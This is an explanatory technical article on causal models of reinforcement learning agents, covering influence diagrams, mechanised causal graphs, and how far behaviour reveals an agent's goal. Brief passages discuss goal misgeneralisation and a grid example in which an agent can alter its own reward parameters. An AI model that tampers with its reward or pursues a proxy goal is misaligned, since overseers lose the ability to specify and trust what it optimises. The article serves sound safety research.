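# Reinforcement learning agents as causal objects: how a policy depends on its environment and when behaviour reveals a goal

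## Reinforcement learning and causal models in brief

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment to collect reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. The policy causes the agent's actions, which alter what happens next, and is itself an effect of the training environment, since the same learning procedure in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

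Both facts affect how much an observer can learn about an agent's goal by watching it. The observer sees actions, and the same actions could come from a policy that pursues the goal its designers intended, from one that pursues a different goal that happened to coincide with the intended one during training, or from a fixed habit with no goal behind it. Telling these apart requires some idea of how the policy would have differed if the environment had been different, which is a causal question. The tools for answering it come from reinforcement learning and causal inference. These fields developed with almost no contact, according to Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

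### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states *s* that the environment can be in;
- a set of actions *a* open to the agent;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ after action *a* in state *s*;
- a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action *a* in state *s*.

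"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the basic model, the agent observes the whole state. If it observes only part of the state, as when a robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process.

A policy π(a | s) completes the picture. Starting from state s₀, the probability of a whole course of events is a product:

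P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The π factors describe the policy, and the P factors describe the environment. Replacing the policy can change the probabilities of later states even though the P factors stay the same.

The return of a single run, or episode, is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which makes the quicker route slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Because both the environment and the policy can be random, policies are compared by their expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher one. Murphy notes that maximising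 expected return is a case of the older principle of maximum expected utility from decision theory.

Designers seldom know the transition probabilities, so a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters from experience. Murphy distinguishes three simultaneous processes: the environment's states change, the agent's internal state changes as observations come in, and the policy's parameters change more slowly. The environment shapes the policy through this slower process.

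Training is the phase in which that process runs. In deployment, when the agent is put to use, the parameters are typically frozen. A frozen policy is still a rule from observations to actions, so the agent can react to what it observes, but the rule no longer changes. Deployment may also bring situations that never occurred in training, where the training reward has not directly constrained what the agent does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the resulting risk that pursuing a proxy goal can produce much the same behaviour as pursuing the intended goal during training, but different behaviour afterwards.

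In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents had one goal object throughout and others had two in succession. The researchers then put each of 108 agents into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 pairings of 24 objects. The training reward did not determine these choices, but they were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, so the most recent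 reward function could not alone explain the agents' behaviour.

### A mouse on an icy floor

A small example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these ideas. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and goes either left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it does not.

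This is a decision process with one step, and the mouse chooses without seeing where the cheese is. Its policy therefore amounts to a single number, the probability of going right. A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese in two ways: it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. The chance of success is

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

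left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

and so the best policy is always to go right.

### Structural causal models

The arithmetic gives the best choice for one setting of the ice and the cheese. A structural causal model adds a systematic way to change the setting. Its endogenous variables are the quantities of interest, and its exogenous variables, or noise, represent unobserved outside influences. A deterministic structural equation sets the value of each endogenous variable from other variables and its own noise, so all the randomness comes from a probability distribution over the noise.

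The mouse needs three endogenous variables: its choice D, its position X and its utility U.

- D = right (the policy)
- X = D if the mouse keeps its footing, and the opposite side if it slips
- U = 1 if the cheese is at X, and 0 otherwise

The noise is whether the mouse slips and where the cheese lies. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the second variable's equation uses the first, so the graph here is D → X → U. Causal models of agents also label D a decision node and U a utility node, and add "mechanism variables" for settings such as p, q and the policy itself.

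Larger environments work the same way. One can write the next state of a Markov decision process as a function of the current state, the action and some noise. Murphy notes that this is standard practice in control theory and causal inference.

**Interventions.** An intervention replaces one or more structural equations from outside and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention replaces an equation with a constant. Lifting the mouse and setting it down on the left square is the hard intervention do(X = left). It removes the arrow from D to X, and the chance of cheese becomes 0.1 whatever the mouse had chosen. A soft intervention replaces an equation with a different function. Sand on the ice might raise p from 0.75 to 0.95, so that the mouse's position still depends on its choice, but more reliably. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives gene knockout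 as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one.

In that work, a soft intervention leaves a variable with the same causes as before. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more broadly, so that a soft intervention can also add or remove causes and a hard intervention is a special case of a soft one. The broader sense is convenient for policies because, when a new agent takes over a decision, its policy replaces the equation that determined the action and may draw on different information. Bareinboim and colleagues accordingly treat putting a policy into effect as a soft intervention on the action variables. A policy's expected return is then a prediction about the effect of that intervention.

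The predicted effect of an intervention can differ sharply from what passive records suggest. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a clinic that offers two treatments, 0 and 1, to patients whose ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − b, where 0 < b < 0.4. Treatment 0 is therefore better.

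Suppose b = 0.1. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because only the oldest patients receive it. Of those on treatment 1, 37.5 per cent recover. If someone assigned the treatments without regard to age, 40 per cent would recover on treatment 0 and 30 per cent on treatment 1. Treatment 1 looks better in the records, although treatment 0 is better, because age influences both the treatment and the recovery. Setting the treatment from outside removes the influence of age on the treatment.

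The same problem arises when estimating a Markov decision process from another agent's behaviour. In a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues, unrecorded stocking errors affect both a manager's orders and the next day's inventory. When the inventory was empty and the manager ordered nothing, it stayed empty 90 per cent of the time. When somebody fixes the order at zero from outside, an empty inventory stays empty 18 per cent of the time. Only the second figure describes the effect of an action, though both look like transition probabilities.

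Structural equations also support counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Suppose the mouse chose right but landed on the left, so it must have slipped. If it would have slipped either way, then choosing left would have landed it on the right. The method is to infer the noise (here, the slip) from what happened, change the choice, and run the equations again with the same noise.

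You can often tell from a graph that one variable carries no information about another, without knowing any probabilities. The test is d-separation, which checks whether a set of known variables blocks every path between the two. A path containing a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C is blocked if B is known. A path containing A → B ← C is blocked unless B, or something that B influences, is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given what is known, in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

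Suppose for now that the mouse picks a side at random, and add its slipping to the graph as a variable S with an arrow into X. On the chain D → X → U, knowing X blocks the path between D and U. Once an observer knows that the mouse is on the right square, the chance of cheese is 0.9 whichever way the mouse meant to go. Where two arrows meet, as in D → X ← S, knowing X instead makes D and S dependent. The mouse's choice alone carries no information about whether it will slip, but an observer who finds the mouse on the left and then learns that it chose right can conclude that it slipped.

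### Moving the cheese

Now let q fall from 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. This is a soft intervention on U, because it changes how the mouse's utility depends on its position. The sums become

right: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

left: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70

and the best choice is reversed. A change to the ice can do the same. In general, the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is therefore best when p and q are both above one half or both below it, left is best when one is above and the other below, and the mouse has nothing to choose between them when either equals one half. If the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up opposite to where it aimed, and the cheese also moves to the left, then right is once more the better choice.

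Whether an actual mouse would adapt to a change in the cheese's likely location depends on when the change happens. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing the mouse on the floor repeatedly, with its choice able to adapt only to earlier episodes. If the cheese is more likely to be on the left in every episode, the mouse can learn to go left. If the change affects only one episode, after the mouse has learned to go right, it still goes right and finds the cheese only 30 per cent of the time. Similarly, retraining can adapt a reinforcement learning agent's policy to a changed environment, but a frozen policy stays the same.

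A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse with a fixed habit of turning right behave identically while the cheese is usually on the right, and also in the first episode after it moves. An observer can tell them apart only if the change lasts long enough for learning to take effect. The cheese-seeker then starts going left, while the other mouse keeps turning right.

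## Drawing a reinforcement learning problem with decision and utility nodes

The structural causal model of the mouse on the ice had an equation for every variable, including the mouse's choice, D = right. A causal influence diagram omits the equation for the choice. It shows what the mouse can choose, what it knows when it chooses and what it is trying to get. One can then work out which policy would be best and compare it with what the mouse does.

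### The definition

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph without cycles, whose nodes fall into three groups:

- chance nodes, drawn as circles, which are aspects of the environment;
- decision nodes, drawn as squares, whose values an agent chooses;
- utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, which take real numbers as values and whose expected sum the agent is taken to maximise.

An edge into a chance node or a utility node represents causal influence. An edge from a variable into a decision node is an information edge, usually dotted, and means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The nodes with edges into a given node are its parents, and a decision can depend only on its parents.

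To get numbers out of the graph, the modeller gives every chance and utility node V a probability distribution P(v | pa), where pa stands for the values of V's parents. Decision nodes get no distribution, because, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, the decisions come from outside the model. A policy fills the gap with a distribution π(d | pa) for each decision node. The probability of any complete set of values is then a product over all the nodes:

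P(all values | π) = [product of P(v | pa) over chance and utility nodes] × [product of π(d | pa) over decision nodes]

This is an ordinary causal model, and the policy's expected utility is the expected sum of the utility nodes in it.

In the mouse's diagram, D → X → U, the decision has no parents. If the mouse goes right with probability r, its expected utility is 0.70r + 0.30(1 − r) = 0.30 + 0.40r, which is highest at r = 1.

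If the mouse can see the cheese, the diagram needs a chance node C for the side the cheese is on, an edge C → U and an information edge C → D. The best policy is then to head for the cheese, which succeeds whenever the mouse doesn't slip, so the expected utility rises from 0.70 to 0.75. This increase of 0.05 is the value of the information to the mouse. The ice and the cheese behave as before, because the modeller's distributions do not cover decisions and so don't change when an information edge is added or removed.

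*Agent Incentives* by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) defines a version with structural equations, the structural causal influence model. The value of each chance or utility node is a deterministic function of its parents and its own noise. A decision node also has noise, which lets the agent randomise, but it has no function until the agent selects one as its policy. Adding the policy gives a structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meaning. In one example, a system shows a user political or apolitical posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together influence the number of clicks. A policy is needed to answer how many clicks the posts actually shown would have received if the user's opinions had been those that apolitical posts produce, because the policy determines which posts the system shows.

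### How influence diagrams became causal

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced influence diagrams in the early 1980s to help people make decisions under uncertainty. Edges between uncertain quantities represented probabilistic dependence. *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling* (Smith, 1989) made Howard and Matheson's results rigorous by treating the graph as a set of statements about conditional independence. According to *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994), decision analysts avoided causal notions largely because nobody had proposed a precise definition of causality.

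Two examples in Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) show that a diagram can represent probabilities correctly while misrepresenting causes. In the first, a person bets on the toss of a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side the person bets on, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no edge from the bet to winning. But on any particular toss, changing the bet would change whether the person wins.

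The diagram in the second example has an extra edge that does not represent a direct influence. A doctor recommends for or against a treatment, the patient decides whether to take it, and the patient may or may not recover. The recommendation affects recovery only through whether the patient takes the treatment. But an unrecorded gene influences both the patient's response to advice and the chance of recovery. Among patients who took the treatment, those who took it against advice therefore tend to differ genetically from those who followed advice, and so their chances of recovery tend to differ too. A diagram without the gene needs an edge from recommendation to recovery to get these probabilities right.

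Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 paper had already defined a "causal influence diagram" that corrects the first fault. In such a diagram, once the values of a node's parents are fixed, the decisions can make no further difference to the node. The coin diagram fails this test because it lacks an edge from the bet to winning. For counterfactual questions, the 1995 paper also required every node downstream of a decision to be a deterministic function of its parents. The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2002 that modellers would have to invent deterministic relationships they knew nothing about, and that what they invented could change the answer to a counterfactual question. His objection also applies to structural causal influence models, although he had described an informal forerunner of them. The objection does not affect expected utility, which depends only on the probabilities.

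In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch used influence diagrams to represent games, with separate decision and utility nodes for each agent. They also gave a graphical test for whether the rule used for one decision can affect which rule is optimal for another, a relation they called strategic relevance.

From 2019, Everitt and his co-authors used influence diagrams, which had helped people make better decisions, to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to optimise an objective. This required a stricter causal condition because the 1994 condition concerns only the effects of decisions. *Agent Incentives* illustrates the difference with a decision D, a variable X that affects the utility U, and a second diagram that omits the edge X → U. If X copies D and U copies X, for example, the second diagram's edges D → X and D → U give the right probabilities under every policy and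 satisfy the 1994 condition, but they wrongly imply that changing X directly would not affect U. The stricter condition requires every edge between variables to have its causal meaning, including edges between variables that no decision affects. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses essentially this definition.

Drawing a reinforcement learning problem with decision and utility nodes requires the modeller to know its causal structure. Everitt and colleagues note that, for artificial agents, much of this structure follows from the designers' own choices.

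### From a bandit to a partially observed environment

The smallest reinforcement learning problem is a one-step bandit. The agent picks an action A, which has no parents, and receives a reward R, whose only parent is A. Bareinboim and colleagues treat such a graph as a template that covers a whole family of bandits, because it doesn't specify how the reward depends on the action. The mouse that cannot see the cheese faces a bandit with two actions. Including the mouse's position X adds detail to the diagram without changing either action's chance of success. If the agent sees some context before acting, such as which side the cheese is on, the context becomes a parent of both A and R.

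The graph of a Markov decision process has separate state, action and reward nodes for each time step, so it has no cycles even if the agent returns to an earlier state. The table lists the parents of each node in four versions of the graph. It follows the convention in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) that the reward depends only on the current state. The first state, S₁, has no parents in any version.

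| Node | Fully observed | Partially observed, no memory | Partially observed, with memory | Fully observed, unknown parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ | Sₜ, Aₜ | Sₜ, Aₜ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Θᵀ |
| Observation Oₜ | (absent) | Sₜ | Sₜ | (absent) |
| Action Aₜ | Sₜ | Oₜ | all observations so far, all earlier actions | all states so far, all earlier actions and rewards |
| Reward Rₜ | Sₜ | Sₜ | Sₜ | Sₜ, Θᴿ |
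| Parameters Θᵀ, Θᴿ | (absent) | (absent) | (absent) | none |

When the agent fully observes the state, the action's only parent is the current state. Because of the Markov property, an agent that knows the transition probabilities and the reward function gains nothing from remembering earlier states.

Memory can help when an agent only partially observes its environment. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse that doesn't know its own position or the cheese's, but can smell which direction the cheese is in before each move. If the smell is always accurate, the mouse needs only the latest one. But memory helps if each smell is independently right 80 per cent of the time and the cheese is too far away for a few steps to change its direction. On its third move, a mouse without memory knows the right direction with probability 0.80, while a mouse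 that remembers all three smells can follow the majority, which is right with probability 0.896. The two mice live in the same environment and differ only in the information edges into their decisions.

The agent may not know the transition probabilities or the reward function. The diagram represents these with hidden parameters, Θᵀ for the transitions, with edges into the states, and Θᴿ for the rewards, with edges into the rewards. Neither parameter has an information edge into an action. The modeller specifies a prior probability distribution over their values. Past states, actions and rewards now carry information about the parameters, so they become parents of later actions.

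For example, suppose the mouse is put on the ice twice. The cheese is on the right with probability q each time, where q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. On the first attempt, either choice succeeds with probability 0.50. The mouse goes right first and remembers only its choice and whether it found the cheese. If it succeeded, the probability that q is 0.9 rises to 0.7, and going right again succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58. If it failed, going left next succeeds with the same probability. The mouse learns from the first attempt, but it follows one policy throughout, which is to repeat the choice after a success and switch after a failure. Training, however, replaces one policy with another, and none of these diagrams has a node for the policy.

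In this last version, rewards have edges into later actions. *Agent Incentives* does not allow utility nodes to have children. Everitt and colleagues had allowed them in 2019 because forbidding them makes this case awkward to model. One way to keep the rule is to represent the reward signal with a chance node that the agent can observe, and to add a utility node with the same value.

The diagrams also vary in how they treat time. The definition above allows a different decision rule at each step, but Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, requires all decision nodes to share one policy function. He also discounts later rewards. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) draws discount factors as separate nodes.

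### Modelling choices that change the conclusions

The reward function R(s, a) in the previous section depends on both the state and the action, which adds an edge Aₜ → Rₜ to the diagrams in the table. The edge matters most for an agent with a discount factor of 0, which cares only about the immediate reward. Such an agent should choose the action with the highest immediate reward if the edge is present, but without the edge its action cannot affect that reward, so every policy is optimal. In general, the edge lets an action affect reward directly, as when a robot is penalised for the fuel its movements use, rather than only through the states it leads to.

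Information edges, which show what an agent observes before it makes a decision, can distinguish two designs that look alike. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways for an agent to learn what a person wants. In reward modelling, the agent is rewarded according to a model trained on the person's feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the agent act side by side to maximise the same rewards. Only the person knows what those rewards are; the agent never sees them and has to infer the person's preferences from what the person does. In this cooperative design, the person's preferences are also a direct parent of the reward, which is a utility node, whereas in reward modelling they affect it only through the feedback. An agent trained by reward modelling is therefore rewarded for the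 wrong thing if the feedback is misleading.

**Whether the utility is the reward signal or what the designers wanted.** The reward-tampering paper separates the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. Its example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. The observed reward is

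Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each parameter is either +1 or −1. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, both parameters take their intended values. If it steps on a parameter's own square, that parameter changes sign.

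The best policy depends on which reward is the utility node, even though the squares and available moves are the same. With the observed reward, the best policy is to set both parameters to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds, while with the intended reward it is to collect only diamonds.

The hidden Θᴿ in the table has no parents, so nothing the agent does can change it. In the grid, the reward parameters take a new value at each step, and the agent's previous action is one of that value's parents. A modeller who draws a fixed Θᴿ therefore assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its reward function.

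Merging the grid's reward parameters with the positions of the agent, rocks and diamonds into a single state variable gives an ordinary and accurate Markov decision process. But the model then has no separate node for the reward function, so one cannot ask whether the agent has a reason to change it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead splits the state into several variables, with causal edges within and between time steps.

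Modellers can also leave out some variables. Everitt and colleagues omit the trained reward model from their diagram of reward modelling because arrows can run directly from its inputs to the reward. They have to include the person's preferences, which are the common cause of the separate pieces of feedback, because the diagram would otherwise not show what causes those pieces to be correlated.

Vague variables cause trouble at any level of detail. Heckerman and Shachter describe the "clarity test" that decision analysts use. A variable passes if someone who could see the past, present and future would know its value. "Cardiovascular status" fails, but the average diameter of a patient's major coronary arteries, measured by angiography a year from now, passes.

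An edge in the graph means that one variable may directly influence another, not that it does, since the distribution at a node may ignore some of its parents. A missing edge rules out direct influence. Different agents can also share a graph. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman drew a diagram of an agent with a safety layer and found that it fitted the baseline agent without the layer equally well.

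### Two readings of a utility node

On one reading, a utility node describes something in the system or its design. A reinforcement learning agent that learns while it operates may store its reward in a machine register, which an engineer can inspect or overwrite. The designers will also have written the function that computes the reward. Holtman uses diagrams this way, as specifications of agents. He explains the difference between a specification and a theory with a game in which a player throws two dice and adds up the numbers. Suppose the player throws two ones and records a score of 12. If the model is a theory of how people play the game, it is wrong, but if it is a specification of the game, the player has made a mistake. In the same way, a diagram that specifies an agent can be correct even if the agent maximises its utility poorly.

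On the other reading, a utility node is the modeller's hypothesis about how the system behaves. Everitt and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction". They point out that if all the learning happens before deployment, the deployed agent runs a frozen policy and receives no reward signal, so the utility node may not describe anything in the running system. They still expect the agent to act as if it were optimising the reward from training, and they judge the diagram good if it predicts the agent's behaviour. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

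MacDermott and colleagues start with an ordinary causal model of a mouse, with variables for the cheese's location, the mouse's movement and whether the mouse gets the cheese. They hypothesise that the movement is a decision and that the mouse's utility depends on getting the cheese. They then derive how a mouse with that goal would behave and compare this with the mouse's actual behaviour.

On the first reading, people can check what the utility node refers to without watching the agent act. But this reading is of little use for an animal, or for any system whose reward nobody wrote down, and a trained system may pursue something other than its training reward. The second reading covers all these cases, but several hypotheses about the agent's goal may predict the same behaviour. If the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to be on the right both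 go right. Their diagrams can have the same graph, D → X → U, and differ only in how U depends on X.

The hypothesis also assumes something about how well the agent pursues its goal. In their 2019 work on incentives, Everitt and colleagues assume the agent is perfectly rational. They describe this assumption as almost always unrealistic, but informative about what increasingly intelligent agents would strive for. If an agent doesn't behave as the diagram predicts, it may have a different goal, or it may be pursuing the proposed goal badly.

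Both readings can be right about the same agent at different stages. During training, the reward is an actual quantity that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy, and a utility node can describe it. Once the policy is frozen, putting the same reward in the utility node means predicting that training produced a policy that pursues it. That prediction may be false, as Brown and Young's maze agents illustrate. The training reward is therefore a reasonable first hypothesis about a deployed agent's utility node, but it needs testing against what the agent does.

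## The policy as a mechanism that depends on other mechanisms

The influence diagram of the mouse on the ice, D → X → U, is the same whether the cheese is usually on the right or on the left. The best policy differs between the two cases, but we have to calculate it outside the diagram, which has no node for the policy and no arrows showing what the policy depends on. Hammond and colleagues make the same point about models in game theory, which people traditionally treat as problems to solve without including the method of solution in the model.

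If the cheese moved permanently, the cheese-seeking mouse's policy would change, but the policy of the mouse with a habit of turning right would not. The diagram cannot show this difference, because a model can represent it only if the policy is a variable with causes of its own.

### Two layers of variables

The choice D, the position X and the utility U are object-level variables, which take a new value in every episode. A mechanised model gives each of them one extra parent, a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on its other parents. Kenton and colleagues mark mechanisms with a tilde:

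- X̃ is the grip of the floor. Its value is p, the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose.
- Ũ is the cheese's usual location. Its value is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right.
- D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Its value is the probability of going right.

The mouse makes only one decision, so its decision rule is its whole policy. An agent with several decisions has a mechanism variable for each.

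A mechanised causal graph shows both layers. For the mouse, it contains these arrows:

- D → X → U, between the object-level variables;
- D̃ → D, X̃ → X and Ũ → U, from each mechanism to the variable it controls;
- X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, the mechanism edges.

If the mouse always adopts the best policy, the structural equation sets D̃ to "right" when (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is positive and "left" when it is negative. This is the same formula that gave the best choice before, but it is now part of the model. For the mouse with a fixed habit, D̃ has no incoming arrows.

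The mechanism edges point the opposite way from the object-level arrows. The mouse's choice influences whether it finds the cheese, while the cheese's usual location influences the rule by which the mouse chooses. The edge Ũ → D̃ is a terminal edge because the mouse responds to the cheese for its own sake, and to the ice only because it affects whether the mouse finds the cheese.

A mechanised graph that also labels the decision and utility nodes represents a mechanised causal game. Hammond and colleagues allow mechanism edges only into decision rules, while Kenton and colleagues also allow them elsewhere. For example, a recommender system's utility might be the number of clicks predicted by a user model that engineers fit to past data. If users reacted differently to recommendations, the fitted model would be different, so there is an edge from the mechanism for users' reactions to the mechanism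 for the utility.

Philip Dawid had drawn a similar graph in 2002, with a parameter variable for each ordinary variable. He acknowledged that the parameters might be linked but did not pursue the links. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) splits the construction into two models. The first is deterministic and covers only the mechanism variables. Each of its solutions supplies the parameters of the second, an ordinary structural causal model for the object-level variables. Describing mechanisms by parameters suits a policy that consists of a neural network's weights. The paper also replaces utility nodes with functions of the other variables. If one agent wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are connected logically rather than causally, and two separate utility nodes would misrepresent that connection.

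### A policy imposed from outside and a policy that training produces

Causal reinforcement learning, the programme of Bareinboim and colleagues, gives the policy a different place in its causal models. The model starts with whatever rule currently sets the action, such as the physicians' practice of choosing treatments by age. Adopting a new policy is an intervention that replaces that rule. In their inventory example, the manager's expected discounted profit over an unlimited number of days is 1, and a particular fixed ordering rule would raise it to 8.2. The calculation takes the new rule as given, because a rule's origin does not affect what it achieves.

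In a mechanised graph, this operation is a hard intervention on D̃, which sets the policy and cuts the arrows into it. Setting the mouse's policy to "left" while q is 0.9 gives a 0.30 chance of cheese, and the mouse's reasons for going right no longer affect the policy. This treats the policy purely as a cause, as a designer needs to do when comparing candidate policies. To predict which policy a training environment will produce, one has to change X̃ or Ũ without intervening on D̃, and follow the arrows into D̃.

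The two approaches also treat other agents differently. Bareinboim and colleagues count the physicians' rule as part of the environment, along with the patients' biology, and set aside the subtleties of systems with several agents. In a mechanised game, one agent's policy can have an arrow into another's, so imposing a policy on the first agent can change the second agent's policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses this to represent commitment. In one of its games, the first player has an action that is better than the alternative whatever the second player does. The first player's payoff in the only equilibrium is 2. By publicly committing to the other action beforehand, the first player gives the second a reason to switch, and gets a payoff of 3.

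### Changing the environment before or after the policy is settled

Once the policy is a variable, the question "what happens if q falls to 0.1?" has two meanings, depending on whether the change comes before or after the policy is settled. The policy can adapt to a pre-policy intervention but stays the same under a post-policy one. Hammond and colleagues represent a pre-policy intervention as an intervention on a mechanism variable, and a post-policy intervention as an intervention on an object-level variable.

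The pre-policy version sets Ũ to 0.1. The change reaches the utility directly, because the cheese is now usually on the left, and through Ũ → D̃, because the mouse's policy becomes "left". The chance of cheese stays at 0.70.

In the post-policy version, Ũ stays at 0.9 and the intervention changes how U depends on X only in the current episode. The policy is still "right", and the chance of cheese falls to 0.30.

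Both answers come from altering the model and finding the policy. For a pre-policy intervention, one alters the model first, and for a post-policy intervention, one alters it after finding the policy.

Whether an intervention comes "before" or "after" the policy depends on whether the agent can take the change into account, not on when the change takes effect. If a person learns today that a shop will move tomorrow and plans accordingly, the move is a pre-policy intervention on that person's plan.

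### How agents choose their rules

The equation for D̃ doesn't determine which policy the mouse adopts when p or q equals one half, because every policy then gives it the same chance of cheese. Hammond and colleagues therefore describe the choice with a rationality relation. For each setting of the other mechanisms, the relation gives a non-empty set of decision rules that the agent might adopt. The mouse's set contains only "right" when (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is positive, only "left" when it is negative, and every possible rule when it is zero.

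This relation is the best-response relation, which contains exactly the rules that maximise the agent's expected utility given everything else. A relation that accepts any rule within some margin ε of the maximum describes an agent that settles for good enough, and another could describe an agent that minimises its expected utility. The choice of relation is an explicit assumption about how policies come about, and real learning algorithms may not satisfy the best-response version. Kenton and colleagues get a single rule instead of a set by assuming that each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good rules, so its policy never switches between them arbitrarily.

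With two agents, the mechanism edges can form a cycle. For example, two mice on a floor without ice each choose a side without seeing the other, and both want company. The best rule for each depends on the other's rule, so the graph contains both D̃₁ → D̃₂ and D̃₂ → D̃₁. A solution is a pair of rules in which each rule is a best response to the other. The three solutions are that both mice always go right, both always go left, or both toss a fair coin to choose a side. If the second mouse wants to be alone instead, the only solution is for both to toss a fair coin, and in that case there would be no solution if the mice could adopt only deterministic rules.

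A cycle of this kind doesn't require causes to run backwards in time. If the mice meet every day and each adjusts its rule to what the other did before, the cycle summarises the rules at which they could stop adjusting. The object-level graph still has no cycles, because within one episode each event comes before its effects.

A single agent can face the same difficulty if it makes several decisions and forgets earlier ones, since the best rule for each decision may depend on the rules for the others. Hammond and colleagues say an agent has "sufficient recall" if the mechanism edges among its own decision rules form no cycle. If every agent has sufficient recall, there is at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

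Several solutions mean several answers to a causal question. Hammond and colleagues' main example is a job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to hire. The payoffs are as follows:

- a job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2;
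- the firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

The best hiring rule depends on who goes to university, which in turn depends on whether the hiring rule makes going worthwhile. In one kind of equilibrium nobody goes, and the worker's expected utility is 5. In another everybody goes, and it is 3.5. In a third, lazy workers stay away while hard workers go half the time, and it is 4.

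Now let a lottery send the worker to university with probability one half, whatever their temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery, education carries no information about temperament, so the firm's best rule is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps the hiring rule from whichever equilibrium it was in, and the worker's expected utility can be anything from 1.75 to 4.25. The graph and the payoffs don't determine a single number, but one can report this range or ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues assume that exactly one solution exists under every intervention, which is a much stronger assumption for games than for a single agent like the mouse.

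An intervention may also be visible to only some agents. Mishra and colleagues extend the framework to such cases and illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners normally serve two years each if both defect and one year each if both cooperate, while a lone defector goes free and the other prisoner serves five. Alice learns that both will now go free if both cooperate, but Bob doesn't, so defecting is still his best policy. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she picks between her two actions at random, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the intervention only made the sentence for mutual cooperation lighter.

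### Which mechanisms can matter to a policy

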